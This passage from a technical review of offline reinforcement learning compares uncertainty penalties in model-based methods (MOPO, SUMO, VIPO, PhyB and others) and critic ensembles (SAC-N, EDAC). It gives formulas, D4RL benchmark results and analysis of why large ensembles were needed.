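| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-probabilities (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
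| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation has or ties for the highest value in every column, but it never leads the pairwise gap by more than 0.04. The last two penalties hardly track the error on halfcheetah. Lu and colleagues suspect that both depend too heavily on the exact shape of each member's predicted distribution. LOMPO's penalty was also designed for a latent space with smoother dynamics.

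MOPO's penalty tracks model error surprisingly well, given that it ignores differences between the ensemble members' mean predictions. This may be because these simulators are deterministic. When there is no real noise to model, a network can only predict a large standard deviation because it has fit the data poorly, so the predicted standard deviation indicates error. The correlation could be much weaker in a stochastic environment.

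On halfcheetah, the correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the model's error falls from 0.82 to 0.61 when the transitions come from policies that exploited the model. On hopper it stays at 0.79. Two robots are too few to tell which result is typical, but on halfcheetah the correlation falls for all four of the better penalties, and in the situation they were designed for. The linear correlation, which is 1 only if the penalty rises in a straight line with the error, is lower still, at 0.52 on halfcheetah and 0.55 on hopper in the second test.

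### Unfamiliar transitions and wrong predictions

Across 30,000 rollouts, the median error rose with the number of steps, but within a single rollout the error tended to jump for a few steps and then fall back. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a penalty can identify these spikes. They marked the 10% of steps with the largest errors, then compared the penalties of randomly chosen marked and unmarked steps. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for the marked step 90% of the time.

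When the test instead marked the 10% of steps farthest from any recorded state and action, the figure dropped to 79%. With only the most extreme 1% of steps marked, the figures were 93% for prediction error and 90% for distance from the data. Disagreement is thus a better sign of a wrong prediction than of an unfamiliar transition, though the difference is smaller for the most extreme cases.

Within a single rollout, a step's distance from the data can be a poor guide to its prediction error. In an example from hopper-medium-expert, predictions were badly wrong for some steps that closely resembled the data and accurate for others far from it. Unlike CQL, a penalty on disagreement can leave an unseen action unpenalized if its consequences are predictable. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may owe their success to these unfamiliar but accurately predicted transitions.

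Detection looks less impressive when the marked steps are rare. For the worst 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, which means that roughly a quarter of the steps above a typical threshold were real spikes and the rest were false alarms. A random penalty would have scored 0.01, so the standard deviation does help identify these errors, but a rule that ends a rollout whenever the penalty is high would discard many good predictions.

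### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation between penalties and model errors doesn't show that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting those errors. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, and the penalty ranks their errors perfectly except that the ten largest errors get the ten smallest penalties. The rank correlation is still 0.994. If those ten errors raise the predicted return, training will push the policy towards them, and the penalty will do almost nothing to stop it.

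MOPO's lower bound depends on the largest ratio of model error to disagreement, which a correlation across all transitions does not measure. Raising λ covers larger ratios but also increases the penalty where the model is accurate. Where the ensemble members agree on a wrong prediction, the ratio can be too large for any usable λ to cover.

The second test doesn't quite reproduce penalized training either, because its policies had exploited a model without a penalty. The penalty discourages a policy from exploiting errors on which the ensemble members disagree, so the errors it still exploits are mostly those on which they agree. The correlation between disagreement and error could therefore be lower along that policy's rollouts. A stricter test would replay policies trained with the penalty.

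A penalty can be useful even if it tracks error poorly, because many errors lower the predicted return or leave it unchanged, and a policy has no incentive to seek those out. The correlation also doesn't predict which robot MOPO will handle well. In the second test, MOPO's penalty tracked errors better on hopper than on halfcheetah, but when Lu and colleagues ran MOPO with its published settings, it scored 17.3 on hopper-medium and 46.5 on halfcheetah-medium. Later work argues that these penalties help for a reason other than model error.

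### Ensemble size, penalty weight and horizon

MOPO generates next states with five models but computes its penalty from all seven, while MOReL uses four for both purposes. Neither choice had much justification. When Lu and colleagues varied the number, they found no best value. More models improved the correlation in some settings and reduced it in others, depending on the robot, the dataset and the penalty. (Ni and colleagues later used 100 models, in a method without a penalty.)

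The number of models also changes the size of some penalties. MOPO's penalty and the pairwise gap are maxima, so adding a model can raise them but never lower them. A λ tuned for seven models may therefore be too large for twelve. The ensemble standard deviation is an average over members and changed much less, so it is easier to tune.

Because errors come in spikes from which a rollout can recover, Lu and colleagues expected long rollouts to be safe as long as the penalty was high during the spikes. Long rollouts have the advantage of showing the policy more of the consequences of its own actions. They tested this on the twelve locomotion datasets, with the following average scores:

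| Settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, published settings | 34.2 |
| One setting for all datasets: ensemble standard deviation, horizon 20, automatic λ | 49.0 |
| The better of two such settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| Separate search for each dataset | 65.2 |

The second row is perhaps the most useful result for someone with a new dataset. That setup uses ten models and adjusts λ during training to move the penalty towards a fixed target size, so nothing has to be tuned for each dataset. The score rose by 43%, even though MOPO's published settings varied by dataset.

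For the last row, Lu and colleagues used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores of settings already tried and uses it to choose the next ones. The search covered all six penalties, up to 15 models, horizons up to 50 and λ up to 100. Each dataset took about 200 hours on one graphics card. The best settings had between 6 and 13 models, λ as high as 39 and horizons as long as 47, whereas MOPO had used horizons of at most 5. The search selected the ensemble standard deviation on six datasets, the ensemble variance on three, MOPO's original penalty on the other three, and the pairwise gap on none.

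A better measure of uncertainty accounts for only part of the improvement. On hopper-medium-expert, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with MOPO's original penalty, using twelve models, a λ of 39 and a horizon of 43. MOPO's poor result on that dataset, far below plain imitation, was therefore mostly due to its settings. The hyperparameter search brought no improvement on halfcheetah-random or halfcheetah-medium.

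Tuning also fell short on the Adroit hand tasks, where the tuned method beat CQL on only one of six datasets, hammer-cloned, by 5.2 to 2.1. On expert data for the pen task, tuning raised the score from 15.1 to 50.6, but CQL scored 107.0. Lu and colleagues suspect that the learned models fail to capture the sparse rewards in these tasks, a failure that a penalty cannot fix.

### COMBO's objection

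In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argued that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are unreliable and that offline methods can do without them. Their evidence came from halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the two tasks in which a policy has to go beyond the recorded behavior. They scaled MOPO's penalty and the model's true error to between 0 and 1, fitted a straight line between them, and judged from the plots that the penalty could not predict the error accurately. They gave no correlation coefficient and tested no other penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about disagreement between the members' means.

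Their own method, COMBO, extends CQL to imagined data. It lowers the critic's values for the states and actions in rollouts and raises them for those in the dataset. If the critic were a table with one entry for each state and action, every update would subtract

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in rollouts, $d$ how often it occurs in the dataset, $d_f$ how often it occurs in the mixture used for training, and β sets the strength. The penalty is large for pairs that are common in rollouts and rare in the data, however accurate the model is there.

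COMBO averaged a return of 5,309 on halfcheetah-jump, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. Its lead was small on ant-angle, where it averaged 2,777 against 2,531 for MOPO and 2,660 for MOReL. In a third task, a robot arm had to close a door after learning from data on opening it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, MOPO in 66% and MOReL in 43%.

Lu and colleagues replied that such results do not show why COMBO does better. It might be because MOPO's uncertainty estimates are poor, because penalizing rewards is a weaker approach in general, or because the implementations differ. The last possibility deserves attention because Lu and colleagues found many differences between published descriptions and released code. MOReL's code contained no HALT state, and its reward function appeared to be hand-coded instead of learned.

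Lu and colleagues' tuned penalties averaged 65.2 on the locomotion datasets, about the same as the 64.1 they list for COMBO. This weakens the claim that uncertainty estimates are too poor to be useful. But the comparison isn't quite fair to COMBO, because its main settings were chosen by a rule that needs only the dataset, while the penalties were tuned for each dataset using returns from the simulator. Lu and colleagues also did not test their penalties on the jumping and angled-running tasks, which prompted the COMBO paper's objection to uncertainty estimates.

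### Measuring distance from the data

Other researchers kept the penalty and replaced the ensemble's disagreement with something else. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) directly challenged the belief that offline methods need ensembles to avoid exploiting a model. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, compare each imagined transition with the recorded ones. They join the state, the action and the predicted next state into one vector $x$ and find its nearest neighbor $x_{\text{near}}$ among the vectors in the dataset. The penalty is

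$$u = \log\big(\lVert x - x_{\text{near}}\rVert_2 + 1\big).$$

SUMO still uses an ensemble to predict next states, but not to estimate their uncertainty.

This measure can detect prediction errors as well as unfamiliar inputs because it includes the predicted next state. If the model predicts an impossible outcome for a familiar state and action, that pair has close neighbors in the data but the whole transition does not. On six datasets, the rank correlation with true error averaged 0.83 for the full vector and 0.63 when Qiao and colleagues left out the next state. MOPO's penalty averaged 0.69 on the same datasets.

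The test of SUMO resembles Lu and colleagues' second test. Policies trained without a penalty produced 10,000 imagined transitions for each dataset, and the simulator replayed them. Over 15 datasets, SUMO's rank correlation with the real errors averaged 0.83, against 0.71 for the pairwise gap and 0.70 for MOPO's penalty. The comparison omits the ensemble standard deviation, the best penalty in the earlier study. But the standard deviation beat the pairwise gap by so little in that study that it probably would not have matched SUMO here.

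Qiao and colleagues then replaced the uncertainty estimates in four existing methods with SUMO. The average score over the 15 datasets rose from 59.7 to 69.3 for MOPO, from 70.7 to 75.1 for MOReL, from 72.2 to 80.3 for a variant of MOReL that cuts unreliable rollouts short, and from 85.6 to 88.2 for MOBILE. Results on individual datasets were less consistent, and MOBILE improved on nine of the 15.

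The size of these gains depends on how well the original methods were run. On the twelve datasets that exclude expert data, plain MOPO averages 52.3 in Qiao and colleagues' runs, and SUMO raises the average to 61.4. Plain MOPO averaged 70.3 in Sun and colleagues' runs on the same version of those datasets, so the difference between the two groups' MOPO results is about twice the gain from SUMO. SUMO's nearest-neighbor search also requires a lot of computation for large datasets with many dimensions.

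Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are concerned with what they call cliffs, places where the density of the data changes sharply. A robot's joint limits can create one. They draw on an earlier result about counts: if the dataset contains a state-action pair $n$ times and one of $|M|$ candidate models is correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted model's total variation error there is at most

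$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|M|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The permitted error doubles when there is a quarter as much data, so it can change abruptly at a cliff. Liu and colleagues found that existing penalties were inaccurate there.

Liu and colleagues' method, ScorePen, trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The network provides an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's density. For data from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the score at a distance $x$ from the center has size $x/\sigma^2$, so it is zero where the data is densest and grows with distance, faster if the distribution is narrow. ScorePen uses the score to lower the critic's targets for imagined transitions. Liu and colleagues report that it outperformed recent model-based methods on D4RL and NeoRL. Unlike SUMO's penalty, ScorePen's depends only on the state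 and action, so it cannot detect a wrong prediction for a familiar state-action pair.

A dynamics model can be accurate on unfamiliar actions, so low ensemble disagreement there is not necessarily a failure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, computed an ensemble's disagreement for every position and step size in a toy task where an agent moves along a line towards a target. Disagreement on unfamiliar actions was often too low to distinguish them from familiar ones, and Wang and colleagues count this as a failure. But if the next position is just the old one plus the step, a network can easily be right about steps it has never seen, and disagreement should then be low.

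Their alternative, DOSER, adds noise to an action, uses a diffusion model to restore it, and treats a large restoration error as a sign that the action is unfamiliar. It then penalizes an unfamiliar action only if a dynamics model predicts that it leads to an unfamiliar state or to a worse state than the best familiar action would. DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets. MOBILE, which relies on disagreement among dynamics models, averages 96.7 on the same nine according to scores listed in *VIPO*, so the toy example doesn't show that ensembles are inferior on the benchmark.

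### Changing how the models learn

A penalty matters less if the models make fewer errors, and *VIPO* therefore alters their training. The method estimates the value of the behavior policy in two ways. One critic learns from recorded rewards and next states, and another learns from those that the model predicts for the same states and actions. If the model were perfect and the data plentiful, the two critics would agree. VIPO adds their squared difference to the model's training loss:

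$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \hat T(s',r \mid s,a)\big] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big(V_{\text{data}}(s) - V_{\text{model}}(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $c$ weights the second term. When the model's value is too low, training makes high-value next states more probable, and when it is too high, less probable. With little data the first critic may itself be wrong, and it then pulls the model in the wrong direction. The accompanying theorem contains a term for this bias, which disappears only as the dataset grows without limit.

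*VIPO* used the walker2d-medium-replay dataset to test how uncertainty responds to missing data. The experimenters chose 1,000 transitions and collected their neighbors, nearly 50,000 in total. They removed a growing share of this group, retrained the models each time, and measured uncertainty at the 1,000 chosen transitions. As more data was removed, uncertainty barely rose with ordinary training but rose steadily with VIPO's training.

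The result for the ordinary models is bad for MOPO, whose penalty should rise where data is missing. But the experiment did not test disagreement, because it used MOPO's noise-based formula for both kinds of model. The pairwise gap or the ensemble standard deviation might have risen in the ordinary models.

VIPO reduced the average prediction error on held-out transitions from 0.173 to 0.121 over twelve D4RL datasets. More than half of this reduction comes from halfcheetah-medium, where the error fell from 0.550 to 0.193. The held-out transitions come from the same datasets as the training data, so the figures do not measure whether the models become more accurate in the regions where a policy would exploit their errors.

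The scores are better evidence on that point, since the experiments replaced only the dynamics models and kept the rest of each method, including its penalty:

| Method | Benchmark | With its own models | With VIPO's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| MOBILE | D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| MOBILE | NeoRL, 9 datasets | 60.7 | 73.3 |
| LEQ | AntMaze, 6 datasets | 61.0 | 64.9 |

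LEQ, which favors low estimates of the return instead of using an uncertainty estimate, did better with VIPO's models on five of the six mazes. On the sixth, its success rate fell from 55.8% to 26.5%. The gain was largest on NeoRL, which suggests that better models matter more where the data is narrower than in D4RL.

Fang and colleagues use a different kind of model. A network that predicts a single normal distribution does badly when an action can have two very different outcomes, such as a foot catching on an edge or clearing it. The predicted mean may lie between the two, at a state that never occurs. Sudden changes in the dynamics can also make ensemble members disagree where data is plentiful.

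Their model instead assigns an energy $E(s,a,s')$ to every possible next state, and the probability of $s'$ is proportional to $e^{-E}$, so several separate states can have low energy at once. Training lowers the energy of the recorded next state and raises that of false ones. Random false states would be too easy to tell apart from real ones, so Fang and colleagues generate almost plausible ones by compressing the real next state into a short code, adding noise to the code, moving it towards lower energy and decoding it. The model then learns to distinguish real next states from close imitations.

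Fang and colleagues' method uses the lowest energy the model can find for a given state and action to determine when to cut a rollout short. It still needs an ensemble of energy models to penalize disagreement about value. They report more accurate rollouts and higher returns, particularly where the dynamics are irregular or the data are sparse.

### Giving more weight to pessimistic models

The ensemble can also make the critic cautious without a separate penalty term. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, treat the true dynamics as unknown and each trained model as one possibility. For a given state and action, their method, PhyB, draws $N$ models from a larger pool and computes $q_i$, the critic's average value over the next states that model $i$ predicts. It keeps the $k$ models with the lowest values and uses the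 target

$$r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i q_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{-q_i/\eta}.$$

A small η puts nearly all the weight on the worst case, and a large one weights the $k$ models equally.

Suppose five models lead to values of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, as in the earlier example for MOBILE. With $k = 3$ and η = 2, PhyB gives 7, 9 and 10 weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, for a weighted average of 7.9. Subtracting one standard deviation from the plain average of 10 gives 8. If all five values were equal, PhyB would not lower the target. It therefore responds to the same disagreement about value as MOBILE does, but its result cannot fall below the lowest of the five values, whereas a penalty with a large λ can push the target arbitrarily low.

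Lin and colleagues prove that pessimism increases with $N$ and decreases with $k$, and they report state-of-the-art results on D4RL and on random environments with fixed settings. They also bound how far the pessimistic return can, on average, exceed the real one. Part of that bound is

$$\frac{2\delta\gamma^2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,d_{\max},$$

where δ is the probability that the true dynamics are not among the sampled models and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between the true dynamics and the selected models in that case. With γ = 0.99, this term alone exceeds the highest possible return unless $\delta\, d_{\max}$ is below about 0.00005.

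Lin and colleagues consider a small δ realistic when the data has good coverage and the pool of models is large. But offline datasets often lack that coverage, and a finite set of neural networks will rarely contain a robot's exact dynamics.

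## How does taking the lowest of many critics penalize unfamiliar actions?

A model-free method has no predicted next states to compare, so its estimate of uncertainty has to come from the critics. The simplest such method trains many critics and uses their lowest prediction as its value estimate. An and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as SAC-N, where N is the number of critics. It does not require a model of the behavior policy, and unlike CQL, it does not have to sample out-of-distribution actions to lower their values.

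Standard SAC already trains two critics and uses the lower prediction to offset overestimation, which occurs even in online learning. BCQ and other early offline methods kept the two critics as a supplement to their main defence against overestimation. An and colleagues tested the minimum as the only defence, using more than two critics.

### The algorithm

Each training step begins with a batch of recorded transitions, usually 256. For every next state $s'$ in the batch, the current policy draws an action $a'$, and the algorithm computes the target

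$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q'_j(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big).$$

Here $Q'_j$ is a slowly updated copy of critic $j$, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. The last term is SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions, and β is its weight. All N critics then move their predictions for $(s,a)$ towards this one target. Finally, the policy changes so as to increase

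$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big].$$

With N = 2 this is ordinary SAC.

Taking the minimum in the target keeps an overestimated value for the next action from raising the values of earlier states. Taking it in the policy's objective means an action scores well only if every critic assigns it a high value. Without this second minimum, the policy would still move towards actions that the critics overestimate on average, even if one critic assigned them a low value.

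### The minimum as a lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound is the ensemble's mean prediction minus a multiple of its standard deviation. To show that the minimum behaves like one, An and colleagues treat the critics' predictions for an action as N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation σ. The lowest draw then averages approximately

$$m - c(N)\,\sigma, \qquad c(N) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right),$$

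where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations and π is the number 3.14, not the policy. This is the earlier example of overestimation in reverse: the lowest of those ten estimates is about three points too low.

Suppose the critics' predictions average 100 for an action in the dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their predictions for an unseen action are too high, averaging 110, but vary more, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the average lowest prediction for each action. The last column covers the case where the critics overrate the unseen action by similar amounts, so the standard deviation of their predictions for it is only 1.

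| N | c(N) | Dataset action | Unseen action, deviation 5 | Unseen action, deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 99.7 | 107.0 | 109.4 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 99.2 | 102.2 | 108.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 107.7 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 98.5 | 94.8 | 107.0 |

With a deviation of 5, the policy still prefers the unseen action when there are ten critics, but narrowly prefers the recorded one when there are 50. The preference switches when c(N) exceeds the difference between the two actions' means divided by the difference between their deviations. Here that ratio is 10/4.5, or about 2.22, and c(N) exceeds it at about 46 critics.

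The multiple grows slowly with the number of critics, and doubling the penalty that ten critics provide takes roughly 670. Adding critics is the only direct way to raise the multiple in SAC-N. MOPO can strengthen its penalty by raising λ, without training another network, and a critic ensemble could do the same by explicitly subtracting a chosen multiple of the standard deviation.

The penalty also accumulates through the targets, as errors do. If the lowest prediction for the policy's next action is always $p$ below the ensemble's mean, the values end up lower by $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 times $p$ with γ = 0.99.

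### Critics that share an error

When the deviation is 1, the unseen action still scores higher with 500 critics, 107.0 to 98.5. Adding more critics is no remedy, because the multiple would have to reach 20, which by the same formula would take about $10^{88}$ critics. Taking the minimum protects against errors that differ between critics, but it barely reduces an error they all share.

In the same example, the unseen action may really be worth 110, and the critics may agree because they have generalized correctly from similar actions. SAC-N would then be right to choose it, but the algorithm cannot distinguish this case from a shared mistake. It can also be too cautious. If the true value is 110 and the deviation is 5, fifty critics are enough to make the policy reject a real improvement of ten points.

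The calculation assumed independent draws, but SAC-N's critics share a design, data and a training target. The shared target can also make the ensemble optimistic. Lee, Han and colleagues (2023) write in *SPQR* that critics have differed mainly because they start from different weights, and they describe the methods for adding more variety as heuristic.

### A separate worst case for each action

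SAC-N can also give a policy a lower value than any of its critics does. For example, a state might have two actions, which one critic values at 10 and 4 and the other at 4 and 10. Both critics give an average value of 7 to a policy that picks each action half the time. SAC-N takes the lower prediction for each action separately, so it gives the policy a value of 4.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) proves a general version of this for discrete actions. SAC-N is equivalent to assuming the worst case within a box whose sides run from the lowest to the highest prediction for each action. The box includes combinations of values that no critic predicted, such as 4 and 4. Their method, ERSAC, mainly uses an ellipsoid fitted to the critics' predictions, which reflects that a critic with a high value for one action may have a low value for another. The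 difference disappears for a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, so it should matter less as a policy gets closer to deterministic.

Chenreddy and Delage also object that ensembles often conflate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This objection applies more strongly to MOPO's penalty, which uses predicted noise, than to SAC-N. Each of SAC-N's critics predicts an average return, and ensemble members can agree about an average even when the outcomes are random, as in the slot-machine example of Ni and colleagues.

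### Penalties measured during training

An and colleagues checked whether the minimum penalizes unfamiliar actions more. They trained SAC-N with ten critics on halfcheetah-medium and measured how far the lowest prediction fell below the mean, for actions from the behavior policy and for actions drawn uniformly at random. The random actions received a much larger penalty throughout training. The penalty closely followed the standard deviation of the critics' predictions, as the approximation predicts, and the difference in penalty between the two kinds of action grew with the number of critics.

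EDAC is a variant of SAC-N with an added term that makes the critics' slopes differ. On walker2d-expert, the standard deviation across its critics was 1.2 for dataset actions and 10.5 for random ones. EDAC used ten critics there, so the formula gives penalties of about 1.9 and 16.4, compared with an average predicted value of 392.

The difference between the deviations for random and dataset actions protects the policy. On the same dataset, An and colleagues tried rewarding the critics for disagreeing about dataset actions. At the strongest setting, the deviations rose to 10.6 for dataset actions and 15.1 for random ones, so the difference was only 4.5, about half of EDAC's. The average predicted value fell to −929, and the policy's return was 368, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. Values this low can result from the penalty accumulating over many steps. If the policy's own actions have a deviation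 of 10.6, taking the lowest of ten critics subtracts about 16.5 at each step, which adds up to about 1,600.

The penalty depends on training time as well as the number of critics. In *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) found that the standard deviation across critics levels off for dataset actions during training but keeps growing for random actions for a very long time, so the same ensemble becomes more conservative the longer it trains.

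Random actions are an easy test, however, because most of them are far from anything in the dataset. As with dynamics models, an average can't show how many overrated actions escape the penalty. Those actions may be close to recorded ones, where the critics disagree less.

### Results on the locomotion datasets

On the 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL and 16.2 for plain SAC. An and colleagues trained each method for three million steps, with four runs per dataset. The table shows each method's scores averaged over the three robots.

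| Data | Imitation | SAC | CQL | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 |
| medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 |
| medium-replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 |
| medium-expert | 62.7 | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 |
| expert | 102.7 | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 |
| full-replay | 50.5 | 51.9 | 91.0 | 94.0 |

SAC-N's lead over CQL is largest on the medium datasets, at 22 points, and only about three points on the expert and full-replay data. This fits the argument that a selective penalty, which can accept unfamiliar actions, should help most where the recorded behavior is mediocre but consistent. The clearest case is hopper-medium, where plain SAC scored 0.8 and SAC-N scored 100.3, about the level of the expert.

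For these results, An and colleagues chose the number of critics, N, separately for each dataset, using 10 for halfcheetah, 20 for most walker2d datasets and 200 or 500 for hopper. EDAC averaged 85.2 with at most 50 critics. Both methods did worse on most of the Adroit hand tasks.

Two comparisons by An and colleagues indicate that the improvement comes from taking the lowest prediction, not just from having more networks. The first used REM, which also trains an ensemble of critics but combines their predictions in random proportions. They adapted REM to continuous actions, tried up to 1,000 critics and reported the best result for each dataset. Its average score was 6.2, below that of plain SAC.

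CQL takes the lower of two critics' value estimates. Increasing the number of critics from two to 100 reduced its score on hopper-medium from 61.9 to 43.7, and its scores also fell on the other two medium datasets. CQL already lowers the values of unseen actions, so taking the minimum over more critics probably makes its estimates too pessimistic.

### How far the policy moves from the data

If SAC-N outperforms CQL by accepting reliable actions outside the data, its actions should differ more from the recorded ones. An and colleagues sampled 500,000 state-action pairs from each medium dataset and measured the distance between the recorded action and the action each trained policy chose in the same state. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL.

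Distance from the data is not an advantage in itself, since plain SAC has no constraint and fails on most of these datasets. The policy also has to come close enough to the data for the critics' values to be usable. Nikulin and colleagues tracked distance and score on halfcheetah-medium with the usual batch size of 256. Scores began to rise only once the mean squared distance from the recorded actions fell to about 0.3. If that is an average over the robot's six joints, whose commands range from −1 to 1, the policy still typically differed from the data by about 0.55 per joint. Part of this distance is unavoidable because the behavior policy's own actions vary at random.

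### Where the scores stand now

Recent papers usually average 12 locomotion datasets, leaving out expert and full-replay, as Fang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues do. Others also leave out the random datasets, which reduces the number to nine. The choice changes the averages considerably, even for the same training runs:

| Method | 18 datasets | 12 datasets | 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.6 | 77.5 |
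| SAC-N | 84.5 | 76.3 | 92.6 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 76.0 | 93.4 |
| NEUBAY | – | 80.1 | 96.2 |
| SUMO | – | 81.5 | 98.3 |
| VIPO | – | 83.6 | 100.8 |
| BFQ | – | – | 92.8 |

NEUBAY is the penalty-free method from Ni and colleagues. The averages for SUMO and VIPO also come from their list of individual scores. BFQ, from *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a policy network that turns random noise into an action in one step.

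VIPO leads SAC-N by 7.3 points on the same 12 datasets, although comparing SAC-N's published 84.5 with VIPO's 83.6 would suggest no improvement since 2021. BFQ's 92.8 also looks far better than VIPO's 83.6, even though BFQ scores eight points below VIPO on nine datasets and almost the same as SAC-N.

Papers also differ in which policy they evaluate. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, reran SAC-N on the nine datasets with their own code. The final policies averaged 83.5, well below the original 92.6, while the best policies from any point in training averaged 95.6. Nearly three quarters of the shortfall from the original result came from hopper-medium, where the final policies scored 40.8 and the best ones 101.8, despite 500 critics. EDAC's final policies averaged 92.9, close to EDAC's original result.

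Finding the best policy requires testing many policies in the simulator, which is impossible when only the dataset is available. Younis and colleagues nevertheless used the best policy from each run in the baseline results for their new locomotion datasets, so those results are not comparable with tables of final scores either.

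## Why were hundreds of critics needed, and what reduces the number?

An early experiment suggested that ensembles of critics would have to be large. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a hopper policy on an expert's data to choose the actions on which an ensemble of critics disagreed least. With either 4 or 10 critics, the predicted values stayed stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. The researchers thought that many more critics might keep the policy close to the data, but would require a lot of computation.

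SAC-N later used hundreds of critics. An and colleagues tried ensembles of 2 to 1,000 critics to find the smallest that roughly matched their reported scores. Five or fewer were enough for every robot on medium-replay and full-replay data, but the hopper's other datasets needed 200 to 500. Replay data contains the actions of many successive policies, so it probably shows what happens for more of the possible changes to an action.

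According to the formula for the minimum, going from 50 critics to 500 strengthens the penalty by only about a third, yet the score on hopper-medium rose from 7.3 to 100.3. Fifty critics would have given the same penalty as 500 if they had disagreed by a third more, so it is more useful to ask why they disagreed so little.

### Critics that slope the same way

A critic's gradient with respect to the action points in the direction in which its prediction rises fastest. On hopper-medium, An and colleagues compared these gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For each ensemble size, they took the lowest similarity between any two critics. Returns were much worse when even the lowest similarity was high.

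This correlation is weak evidence by itself. Ten critics form 45 pairs and 500 critics form 124,750, so the lowest similarity tends to fall as the ensemble grows, whatever causes the better returns. The claim that gradient alignment is the cause depends more on a mathematical argument.

Let $a$ be a recorded action with $d$ dimensions, and let $q_j$ be the gradient of critic $j$ at that action, scaled to length 1. Suppose that all the critics predict the same value at $a$ and that their predictions change linearly nearby. A step of length $k$ in a direction $w$ then changes critic $j$'s prediction by $k\,w^\top q_j$, and the variance across the ensemble becomes

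$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) = k^2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. Because every gradient has length 1, the variances in $d$ perpendicular directions add up to $1 - \lVert\bar q\rVert^2$, where $\bar q$ is the average gradient.

Now let the lowest cosine similarity between two critics be $1-\epsilon$. The squared length of $\bar q$ is the average of all $N^2$ products $q_i^\top q_j$. Of these, $N$ pair a critic with itself and equal 1, and the rest are at least $1-\epsilon$. It follows that

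$$\lVert\bar q\rVert^2 \ge 1 - \frac{N-1}{N}\,\epsilon,$$

so the total variance of the gradients is at most $\frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$. The smallest of $d$ variances cannot exceed their average, and there must therefore be a direction $w$ in which

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\epsilon.$$

The hopper has three action dimensions. With ten critics, ε = 0.1 and a step of 0.5, which is a quarter of the range of each motor command, the variance is at most 0.0075, so the standard deviation is at most 0.087. Taking the lowest of the ten predictions then subtracts only about 0.14.

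The bound does not establish whether the predictions rise in that direction, and training pushes a policy toward higher predictions. But the same assumptions imply that every critic has a slope of at least 0.91 along the average gradient. A step of 0.5 along that gradient raises even the lowest prediction by at least 0.45, so taking the minimum does not keep the policy from moving that way.

Both assumptions are simplifications. Critics' predictions never match exactly on recorded actions, and any remaining difference can add to the variance. Neural networks are also only approximately linear over short distances, and half a unit may be too far. Scaling the gradients to the same length is another simplification. The gradients of real critics can point in the same direction but differ in length, so their predictions can vary more than the bound allows. The lowest prediction still rises as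 long as all the critics slope upwards.

The bound also does not explain why the hopper is the difficult case. Halfcheetah has six action dimensions, which lowers the limit on the standard deviation from 0.087 to 0.061, yet ten critics were enough there. The hopper's critics may be more closely aligned, or the hopper may fall after fewer bad actions.

### EDAC's diversity loss

An and colleagues' remedy, EDAC, trains the critics to slope in different directions. To the usual loss it adds

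$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j} q_i^\top q_j,$$

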